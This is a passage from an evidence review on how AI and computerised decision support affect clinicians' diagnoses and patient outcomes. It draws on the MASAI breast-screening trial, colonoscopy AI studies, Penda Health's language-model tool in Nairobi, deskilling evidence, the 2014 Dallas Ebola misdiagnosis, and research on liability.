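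*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) provides the most reliable average, combining 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, with 1.2 million patients. Alerts and similar prompts increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The gain was between 10 and 62 points in the best quarter of trials, but the researchers could not explain most of the variation between trials.

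Thirty of the trials also measured clinical results, such as whether patients reached their target blood pressure. The typical gain was 0.3 percentage points. We should expect a small effect when a prompt changes care for few patients and that care helps only some of them. If six more patients in every 100 receive a treatment that benefits one in 20, 0.3 more in every 100 will benefit. Such a gain can still be worthwhile across a million patients if the alert takes little of clinicians' time and attention.

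These trials provide little evidence about diagnosis. Kwan and colleagues excluded specialised diagnostic systems, and more than half of the trials concerned prescribing. An alert about a drug interaction comes after the doctor has made a diagnosis, so it can work correctly even if that diagnosis is wrong.

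## Trials and before-and-after studies of diagnostic AI in routine care

Wrong advice misled clinicians in experiments, but the advice was wrong far more often than it is in routine care. In field studies the tool's error rate is realistic, but researchers rarely know what a clinician would have decided without the tool. They compare groups of patients, so they can't separate the harm from bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

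### AI in breast screening

The largest randomised trial is MASAI, which ran within Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned the mammograms of 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In standard screening, two radiologists read each examination. In the alternative, described by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of examinations.

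Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
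| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists thus found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

The researchers showed the score early to create what they call a "beneficial bias". They hoped radiologists would search harder when the score was high and raise fewer false alarms when it was low. The danger is that a radiologist who sees a score of 3 will search too little.

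Radiologists were told to recall every woman the software ranked in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

### Whether the radiologists relaxed

An interval cancer is diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers are the best available test of whether radiologists became less careful when using the software, because the detection rate counts only cancers found at screening. Suppose software helps radiologists find 20 extra cancers, but they miss five unmarked ones they would otherwise have found. The number of detected cancers rises by 15, and the five missed cancers stay hidden until the women develop symptoms.

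The interval cancer rate is an imperfect measure because some interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers to determine which cancers had left signs.

In the MASAI trial, there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in the interval cancer rate, which they narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer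 screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference of 11 cancers.

Sensitivity, which here counts interval cancers as missed, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. About two-thirds of this improvement comes from the extra detections and the rest from fewer interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra ones would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may help some women, but other cancers might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

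MASAI is consistent with the eye-tracking experiment, in which radiologists found 45% fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening in Norway, and a lower score to the other 13%. If Swedish cancers are similar, radiologists working without AI find about 0.65 cancers per 1,000 women (13% of 5.0) that the software would not give its top score. Losing 45% of these detections would mean about 0.3 fewer cancers found per 1,000 women.

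The upper end of MASAI's confidence interval corresponds to an increase of about that size (18% of 1.76 is 0.32). Radiologists may therefore have relaxed as much as they did in the laboratory without the trial showing it, though the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women would still have outweighed the loss. This is a rough estimate, because the software also marked examinations that scored 8 or 9. The trial suggests that the earlier upper estimate from English data, two to three extra missed cancers per 1,000 women, is much too high for a programme like Sweden's.

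If radiologists using AI do overlook more of some kind of cancer, it could plausibly be invasive lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram. It was the only common type that radiologists found less often with AI than without it (31 cases versus 40). The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that did not support the idea that AI gives lobular cancers low scores.

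Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience. This may matter, because the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram-rating experiment followed wrong suggestions most often. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez says that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

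### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In two randomised trials described by Sánchez, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients (Repici and colleagues) and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients (Wang and colleagues). The gain in routine practice may be smaller. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026) reports a rate of 29.5% in 12,214 colonoscopies with AI and 27.3% in 5,390 without it. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, about equally often in both groups (5.6% and 5.7%).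 The patients were not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The marks AI adds to a colonoscopy video are quick to check, but a doctor who is unsure about a marked growth may remove it to be safe. The 2026 review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. Removing them costs money and worries patients without preventing cancer.

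The software can also mark only what appears on the screen, so it will miss an adenoma behind a fold of the bowel if the doctor withdraws the camera without looking there. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (2025) found almost no gain among doctors with low detection rates (20.0% with AI, 19.3% without), though this group contained only two doctors. But trainees' detection rate rose from 27.2% to 51.5% with AI, also in a small sample.

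The detection rate has the same limitation in colonoscopy as in mammography, and it also doesn't distinguish a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses a second from one who finds both. The equivalent of MASAI's interval cancers would be bowel cancers diagnosed after a clear colonoscopy, which take years to count. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) points to ACCEPT, a large study still under way, for evidence on whether AI reduces bowel cancer and deaths from it.

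### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Each time an officer moves on from an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis, Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the entry and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red alert. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can then continue without changing the entry. Officers therefore record their own view before the tool comments on it.

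*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda randomly gave this tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. They handled 20,589 visits with the tool, while their colleagues handled 18,990 without it. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to graded a random sample of 5,666 records.

In the main period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The paper's figures imply diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI Consult and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%.

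These error rates are high partly because graders counted any clinically meaningful fault. Two physicians who graded the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups look smaller, so it is not a reason to doubt the improvement. A bigger concern is that the physicians judged care from the written record alone, and the tool encouraged officers to write more. By the end, their notes had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore reflect better documentation. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

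At first, the tool's red alerts had little effect on clinicians. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on some part of the record was still red. For comparison, the software also ran silently for clinicians who could not see it. Early on, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda made the software faster and adjusted its prompts to reduce irrelevant alerts. From March it also recruited respected colleagues to explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in diagnostic errors was 6% in the first month, which could be chance, and 16% afterwards.

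Coaching clinicians to clear red alerts has a risk, because they can also clear one by following bad advice. The strategy makes sense only if the alerts are informative. These were, since graders found errors in 46% of the diagnoses that the tool left in red and 21% of those it left in green. But the error rate among green diagnoses was still high enough that officers could not treat green as proof that a diagnosis was right.

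Visits took longer with the tool (a median of 16.4 minutes, against 13.0 without it), partly because officers spent time responding to it. In follow-up calls eight days later, the share of patients who said they were not feeling better did not clearly differ between the AI group (3.8%) and the other group (4.3%).

### What happened to the patients

A second trial measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment was counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level,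 or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably reversed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The adjusted result is consistent with a moderate benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

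Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Few tools could halve the failure rate in primary care, where most patients recover whatever the clinician does. But experts who reviewed 2,000 records judged the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better in the AI group. Like the reminders in Kwan and colleagues' review, the AI clearly changed clinicians' work but had at most a small effect on patients' health.

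Two features of the trial may have narrowed the difference. Penda added no incentives to follow the tool, although the tool's effect had grown in the earlier study after the coaching began. The trial also started in the same network four days after that study ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for 11 weeks and may have kept what they learned.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of those, the officer had followed only some of the advice or none, because officers followed it fully in only 195 cases overall. Since most of the advice was sound,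 under-reliance was probably a much bigger problem than over-reliance.

There is little other evidence of this kind. The systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026) included 11 studies, only five of which reported patient outcomes.

### Whether unaided performance declines

An AI tool could help clinicians while they use it and still leave them worse at working without it. The main evidence for such deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients beforehand (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). In a linked comment quoted by Healthcare in Europe, Omer Ahmad of University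 College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

Other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so doctors may have been busier or more tired (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors used AI in 734 of those 1,382 colonoscopies. If they tended to use it for patients who were likelier to have adenomas, the unaided group would have had fewer to find. The odds of finding one were still 31% lower after statistical adjustment, but adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody recorded.

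The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline was larger at centres with higher starting rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre whose rate was high partly through luck will tend to fall back towards its usual level. The researchers also said that the decline occurred at several centres and among most of the doctors, so bad luck at a single centre is unlikely to explain it. A stronger study would have followed similar centres that did not introduce AI over the same months.

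MASAI also happened to test whether working with AI makes radiologists worse at reading without it. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so people who regularly worked with AI also read the standard group's images unaided. If their unaided reading had got worse, detection in the standard group would have fallen, and AI would have looked better than it was. The detection rate in that group was 5.1 per 1,000 among roughly the first 40,000 women and, calculated by subtraction from the final totals, about 4.5 per 1,000 among the remaining 13,000. In the AI group the rate rose from 6.1 to about 7.2. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with AI and came to trust it more. The fall in the standard group is consistent with deskilling, but it amounts to about eight cancers and could easily be chance.

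In Nairobi, by contrast, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response to at least one part of the record was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used the tool. It stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may also have learned what to write in a note to avoid a red alert. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last with the tool switched off.

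The word "deskilling" can mean a loss of ability, a drop in effort, or a failure to learn a skill at all. Doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies probably did not forget so quickly what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully without the software because they had grown used to its help. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by timing the examination, tracking the doctors' eyes and testing whether a reminder to search carefully restores the old detection rate. A reminder should improve detection if the doctors were making less effort, but do little if they had lost the ability.

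A before-and-after study would miss the harm to trainees, because they have no earlier skill to lose. The trainees who found almost twice as many adenomas with AI might be learning from it or depending on it. To find out which, a study would have to test them without AI against trainees who had learned without it. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports on a conference where the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled similar worries that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade said that 15 to 20 years later they rarely needed to. This is reassuring only where the new method can also deal with its own failures, and a doctor who cannot diagnose without a language model has no such fallback when the model is wrong.

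How much lost skill matters also depends on how often clinicians work without the tool. Suppose AI raises a centre's adenoma detection rate by 2.2 percentage points, as in the large routine comparison, but the rate in unaided colonoscopies falls by the 6 points seen in Poland. The centre would find adenomas in fewer patients overall unless it used AI in at least 73% of colonoscopies. With the 14-point gain in Repici's trial, it would need AI in only about 30%. The Polish centres used AI in 53% of colonoscopies. These figures come from different countries, so they show only that a partial rollout could be worse than using AI for everyone or for no one.

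*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes that evidence is still scarce on whether doctors gain or lose skill over time. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline.

### Why field results look better than laboratory results

Much of the difference comes from how often the tool is wrong. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, errors planted in half of one group's cases lowered diagnostic accuracy in those cases by about 37 percentage points. About 4% of the red alerts that experts reviewed in Nairobi were unsafe or inappropriate. If each of these lowered accuracy as much as a planted error did, the average fall across visits with red alerts would be about 1.6 points. The earlier Penda study found a gain of 5.5 points across all visits. The tool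 would therefore still do more good than harm even if clinicians were as easy to mislead in a clinic as in an experiment.

The advice in these field studies was also often easier to check than a proposed diagnosis. A doctor can look at a marked polyp, and an officer can see at once that a note lacks a temperature or blood pressure. But a low risk score, a green tick or an unmarked scan is still hard to check. Timing may also have helped, since Swedish radiologists finished reading before they saw the marks and Kenyan officers wrote their diagnosis before the tool commented on it. None of the trials varied the timing, so we can't tell from them how much it contributed.

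Finally, the studies measure different things. An experimenter can report accuracy separately for cases in which the AI's advice was wrong, whereas MASAI counted all cancers and the Nairobi trial counted all treatment failures. Both outcomes can improve on average even if a few patients do worse because their clinician trusted the tool.

### Harms that these trials could miss

A trial can be large enough to detect a common benefit but far too small to detect a rare harm. In the Nairobi trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such outcomes.

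Reviewers also attributed no serious event to the tool. When researchers see no cases of a harm in *n* patients, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For 4,693 patients, that is about one in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a harm at that rate would affect around 250 patients annually.

Even this calculation holds only if reviewers recognise the harm. They can when a tool recommends a dangerous drug and the clinician prescribes it, but omission errors are much harder to attribute. Korom and colleagues describe three safety reports in which AI Consult failed to prevent a mistake, including a child's misdiagnosed peptic ulcer and a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. They did not count these as harm caused by the tool because it had not recommended anything dangerous. But if the absence of a warning had reassured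 the clinician, the tool would have contributed to the mistake, and a reviewer cannot tell from one patient's record whether this happened. Researchers would have to compare how often clinicians with and without the tool made mistakes in the cases where it gave no warning.

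## Incident reports, legal claims and surveys

Incident reports and legal claims can reveal harms too rare for trials like those in Nairobi to detect. They start with a patient who was harmed or nearly harmed, and investigators work back to the causes. They also cover conditions that experimenters usually remove, such as a department busy with another project or a screen that nurses and doctors see differently.

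### Why reports of harm do not give a rate

To work out how often a tool causes harm, researchers need to know how many times people used it. Nobody files a report when a tool works normally, so this number is usually missing.

The number of harmful uses is also incomplete. NHS England's *Using AI to support NHS Resolution with negligence claims prediction* reports about 240 million activities by NHS trusts in 2018–19 and just over 15,000 compensation claims a year. That is about one claim for every 16,000 activities, but this ratio is a poor measure of how often patients come to harm, because almost half of the claims ended without damages and most safety incidents never lead to a claim, according to the National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025). By contrast, the estimate cited by Sánchez that 5.08% of US adult outpatients experience a diagnostic error each year came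 from three defined groups of patients, so the researchers knew the total number of patients in each group.

Colicchio and colleagues reported in 2019 that most US contracts for record systems had clauses that barred hospitals from disclosing usability and safety problems. A federal rule has since restricted such clauses.

### The missed Ebola diagnosis in Dallas

In July 2014, during an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked doctors to consider the disease in anyone with a fever who had recently been in an affected country. Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas passed the advice on and put up signs in its emergency department. Its record system already had a question about travel for every emergency patient, according to the written statement of the hospital group's chief clinical officer, *Testimony of Dr. Daniel Varga* (Varga,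 2014). But Varga told a US House of Representatives hearing that the staff had received no face-to-face training on Ebola.

Thomas Eric Duncan, who had recently arrived from Liberia, came to the department on the night of 25 September with a mild fever, abdominal pain, dizziness, nausea and a headache. Relias Media's *A tragedy of errors* (2015) summarises what an expert panel later found:

1. A nurse asked about travel while screening Duncan for flu, and he said he had recently come from Africa. The nurse entered this in the record but did not tell the doctor in person, as a prompt on the screen instructed.
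2. The system had no automatic alert for the answer, and nothing prompted anyone to ask again.
3. The doctor or a scribe wrote in another part of the record that Duncan was from the Dallas area.
4. Duncan's temperature reached 103°F, and his score on a four-point scale used to screen for sepsis rose to 3. An electronic board showed scores of 2 or more in red. The nurse who noticed the change did not mention it to the doctor, and the doctor who discharged him did not acknowledge the alert.
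5. Staff diagnosed sinusitis and sent him home.

Duncan returned by ambulance on 28 September, and a test confirmed Ebola two days later. He died on 8 October. Two nurses who had cared for him caught the disease and recovered.

An experiment on alerts would probably have examined only one of these steps. In Dallas, several people could have stopped the error, and each may have assumed that someone else had the information. The panel also found that the department was preoccupied with launching a trauma programme and had shortened triage to improve patient satisfaction. The hospital group's chief executive linked the emphasis on satisfaction to complaints about overcrowding, according to KUT's *Independent Review Says Texas Health Presbyterian Was Not Prepared For Ebola* (2015).

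*EHR Challenges at Texas Hospital Led to 2014 Ebola Misdiagnosis* (Health Data Management, 2015) reports that the panel blamed poor communication and over-reliance on the record to convey critical information. Staff relied on the system to pass the nurse's entry to the doctor, but the doctor did not receive it. This differs from automation bias because the entry was correct.

### Conflicting accounts and hindsight

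The hospital changed its explanation twice within days, according to the Dallas Observer's *Presby Would Like the Media to Please Stop Rehashing Its Ebola Crisis*. Aasen (2014), in *Ebola Patient Denied He Had Been Exposed, Dallas Hospital Says*, and Health Data Management's *Ebola Misdiagnosis by Texas Hospital Leads to EHR Changes* include more of the hospital's wording.

| Date | Source of the account | Why the doctor did not know about the travel |
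|---|---|---|
| Early October 2014 | Hospital | The team did not fully communicate what the nurse had learned |
| 2 October | Hospital | Nurses and doctors had separate workflows, and the travel history did not automatically appear in the doctors' one |
| 3 October | Hospital | No flaw in the record; the history was available to doctors too |
| December | Emergency doctor | The information was "not easily visible" in the usual workflow |
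| September 2015 | Expert panel | Nobody passed the information on in person, and the system had no automatic alert |

The doctor's account suggests how the hospital's statements of 2 and 3 October could both be partly true. A travel history can be available to a doctor who looks for it but not appear on the screens the doctor normally uses. The hospital group would not say why it had changed its mind. Two weeks later, Varga testified that the group had inadvertently given out inaccurate information. Varga also said the hospital had moved the screening questions to a better place in the record and added a pop-up warning. These changes do not prove that the old screen caused the error, since a hospital might improve a screen for other reasons. A log of the pages the doctor opened that night would be better evidence than any of these statements.

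Most of the people who gave accounts also had something to lose. The doctor, Joseph Howard Meier, answered a newspaper's questions in writing through a lawyer, according to the Associated Press' *Dallas Ebola Patient's ER Doctor Missed High Fever* (2014). When the panel reported, the hospital had settled with Duncan's family and one of the infected nurses was suing its parent company, according to Medical Xpress (2015). The parent company had convened the panel, although the members were paid only for travel expenses.

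What Duncan told staff is also disputed. According to the record, he had come from Africa, but his sister and fiancée said he had told staff he was from Liberia. Meier said that knowing about Liberia would have prompted a call to the CDC. The hospital said Duncan had denied being around anyone ill, while neighbours in Monrovia said he had helped a young woman who later died of Ebola.

The clues that Duncan had Ebola were less clear at the time than they seem in hindsight. He had a fever of 103°F and had travelled from Africa, but no US hospital had ever diagnosed the disease, and his symptoms fitted many illnesses that were more common. Meier thought the high temperature alone would probably not have suggested Ebola.

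Publicity then changed how doctors saw similar patients. Weekly inquiries to the CDC about possible Ebola cases rose from an average of ten before Duncan's diagnosis to a peak of 227 in mid-October, according to *Clinical Inquiries Regarding Ebola Virus Disease Received by CDC*. Most of the increase concerned people with no risk factors. By the time of the House hearing, the CDC had handled more than 300 consultations with hospitals that suspected Ebola, and only Duncan's case had been confirmed. Reports about a medical tool can likewise multiply after a well-known failure without a matching rise in actual failures.

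Missing the diagnosis was an error under the definition used here, because the CDC had already asked doctors to consider fever and travel together, and both were in the record. The screen's contribution is much less certain. Upadhyay, Sittig and Singh (2014), in *Ebola US Patient Zero*, treat the case as both a misdiagnosis and an ineffective use of the record. They acknowledge that record systems have serious usability problems but argue that no system replaces taking a history.

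### Koppel's study of order entry

Asking many clinicians about their work can show whether a problem recurs, which a single case cannot. The best-known early study of this kind is *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, by Koppel and colleagues (2005). Between 2002 and 2004 they surveyed 261 junior doctors at one US teaching hospital, interviewed staff and watched them use the system for ordering drugs. Earlier research had mostly examined how many errors such systems prevented.

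Koppel and colleagues identified 22 types of error risk that the system made more likely. For example, the screen showed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors mistook these for normal doses. If a drug came in 10-milligram tablets, they took 10 milligrams to be the normal dose even when it was 20 or 30. Doctors also had trouble seeing all of a patient's drugs together, because the system spread them over several screens. Three-quarters of the doctors surveyed reported seeing risks of these kinds.

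Critics objected that the researchers had counted reported risks rather than wrong prescriptions or injured patients. If 50 doctors remember the same near miss, a survey can record it 50 times. The study also did not compare computer orders with paper orders, which have their own risks, such as illegible handwriting. It covered one hospital and one system, and some of the problems came from how the hospital had organised its work. For instance, notices about renewing antibiotics were on paper charts, while doctors placed their orders on the computer.

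These objections are convincing against anyone who cites the study as proof that order entry does more harm than good. They matter less to the study's main finding, that a system can create new ways to make a mistake while removing old ones. System designs have changed since then, so the list of 22 is now mainly of historical interest. The study also examined prescribing rather than diagnosis.

### Claims and safety reports about records

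In *Electronic Health Record–Related Events in Medical Malpractice Claims*, Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2019) looked for similar problems in lawsuits. They found 248 cases involving health software, less than 1% of those coded in 2012 and 2013 in a large US claims database. The main issue was diagnosis in 28% of the 248 (about 69 cases), drugs in 31% and complications of treatment in another 31%. More than 80% of the 248 cases involved moderate or severe harm.

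The high share of severe harm probably reflects which patients sue, because a minor injury is seldom worth the cost of a lawsuit. The figure of less than 1% may understate how often software contributed. A person coding a claim can recognise a system failure or a wrong click in a menu, but may not notice that copied text, an overloaded screen or a missed result notification influenced a doctor's thinking.

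Internal investigations can examine causes in more depth. Meeks, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns*, examined 100 investigations by a US Veterans Affairs office responsible for software safety. Seventy-four involved unsafe technology and 25 involved unsafe use of it, and 70% had more than one type of cause. This split partly depends on who collects the reports, since staff are more likely to tell a software office about software faults. As in Dallas, it can also be hard to say whether a clinician misused a screen or its design made the mistake likely.

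Reports about newer AI tools are at an earlier stage. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that AI scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-seven such tools were in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. The findings don't show whether scribes make more of these errors than tired doctors do.

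The first negligence claims in England to name AI as a possible factor have appeared, but they may be hard to count. A freedom of information request, *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)*, asked NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, how many had involved software or AI as a primary cause. NHS Resolution filed the request under equipment malfunction, lack of facilities and problems with medical records. A doctor's acceptance of a plausible but wrong suggestion does not fit neatly into any of those categories. Court judgments will not quickly provide the missing information either, because NHS Resolution settled or closed a record 84% of clinical negligence claims in 2025/26 without formal legal proceedings.

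### Liability as a pressure to defer

English law has not yet settled when a doctor may follow or reject AI advice. The usual test is whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way and whether their view has a logical basis. NHS Resolution's guidance, updated in September 2026, says no case law has clarified how this test applies to AI. It advises clinicians always to check an AI result before making a decision. NHS Resolution expects patients to bring far more claims against the NHS organisation that treated them than against the software's developer.

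Research with mock juries suggests that rejecting AI advice could be legally risky for doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes simulated trials by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When software had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when software had flagged it. In both trials, jurors sided with the patient less often when the software had agreed with the radiologist, although the patient's injury was the same.

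Radiologists who know this have a reason to defer to the software. Suppose it flags 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are clear, and five of those patients have a disease. If the radiologist trusts their own reading, those five could sue and point to the ignored flag. Ordering more tests for everyone would give 95 patients a test they did not need, but few of them are likely to sue. Fear of liability could therefore raise the adoption rate and lower the resistance rate when the software reports something abnormal. The extra tests might be worthwhile for a brain bleed, but the radiologist would be ordering them partly for self-protection. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine.

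A doctor who accepts wrong advice from the software without checking it may also have to explain that to a court. NHS Resolution's list of questions includes whether the clinician failed to apply their own judgement. Jurors in the mock trials were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned the software's error rate. Related work by Bernstein's group suggests that double-checking AI results could also reduce a doctor's legal risk, but double-checking takes time.

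These experiments measured jurors' decisions, but no one has measured whether fear of such jurors changes what doctors do. The Swedish screening trial is a small counterexample, since its radiologists often went against the software's highest-risk rating. However, Sweden compensates most injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence, so its radiologists may have less to fear than American ones. Researchers could test the effect by telling a random half of radiologists that a mock court would review their decisions, then giving everyone the same mix of correct and false flags. If fear makes radiologists defer to the software, those expecting a review should accept more of the false flags.

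Doctors' organisations want to shift some of the legal risk of AI away from doctors. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients and to require AI companies to carry liability insurance. In Britain, the Medical Protection Society argues that doctors should not automatically be liable when a tool that someone else built or installed contributes to harm, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. Such changes might reduce defensive testing, but could also weaken doctors' incentive to check the tools' output.

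### What clinicians say about their use of AI

Survey estimates of how many doctors use AI depend on which uses are counted. In a 2024 AMA survey, 66% of US physicians said they used some form of AI at work, up from 38% a year earlier, but only about 12% used it to help with diagnosis. Most other uses were for paperwork, translation and summaries. In *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2024), a fifth of the 1,006 British general practitioners surveyed said they used language models or similar tools in clinical practice. Of those users, 28% asked for possible diagnoses, or about 6% of everyone surveyed. In a larger survey published by the Nuffield Trust in late 2025, 28% of British general practitioners said they used AI at work. The share using it for diagnosis has probably grown since 2024 too, but these figures do not show by how much.

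Doctors' accounts of how they check AI answers are weaker evidence than their accounts of whether they use AI. Most would probably say that they check, and many would be sincere. In the skin-disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians persuaded by misleading citations could truthfully have told a survey that they checked the sources.

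## Tests of ways to reduce the errors

A safeguard can make clinicians follow wrong advice less often without making them better at recognising it. Suppose a warning makes a clinician more suspicious of all advice, raising the resistance rate from 0.65 to 0.80 and lowering the adoption rate from 0.65 to 0.50. In the earlier example, where the clinician is right in 70% of cases and the tool in 85%, accuracy with the tool would fall from about 83% to 81%. To help clinicians tell good advice from bad, a safeguard has to raise the sum of the two rates. Few experiments report both rates, so the evidence on this is often indirect.

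### Suggestions before or after the doctor investigates

Doctors do not always know when they need help. In one trial of Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses, junior doctors in children's clinics sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) cite this trial in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* and argue that such advice also comes too late. Doctors think of a few diagnoses within seconds, and these determine what they ask the patient and later type into the program.

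Kostopoulou and colleagues therefore tried showing suggestions at the start. They asked 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to diagnose nine simulated patients online, requesting whatever history, examination findings and test results they wanted. One group had no help. A second group saw a list of about 17 possible diagnoses for at least 20 seconds before asking anything. A third group gave a diagnosis first, then saw which diseases their questions had not ruled out. In every case, a more common disease explained some of the symptoms. One patient had a pulmonary embolism that could be mistaken for a chest infection.

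GPs were right in 63% of cases without help, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early list did significantly better than no help. It led to about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, and the GPs given it did not ask significantly more questions or take longer.

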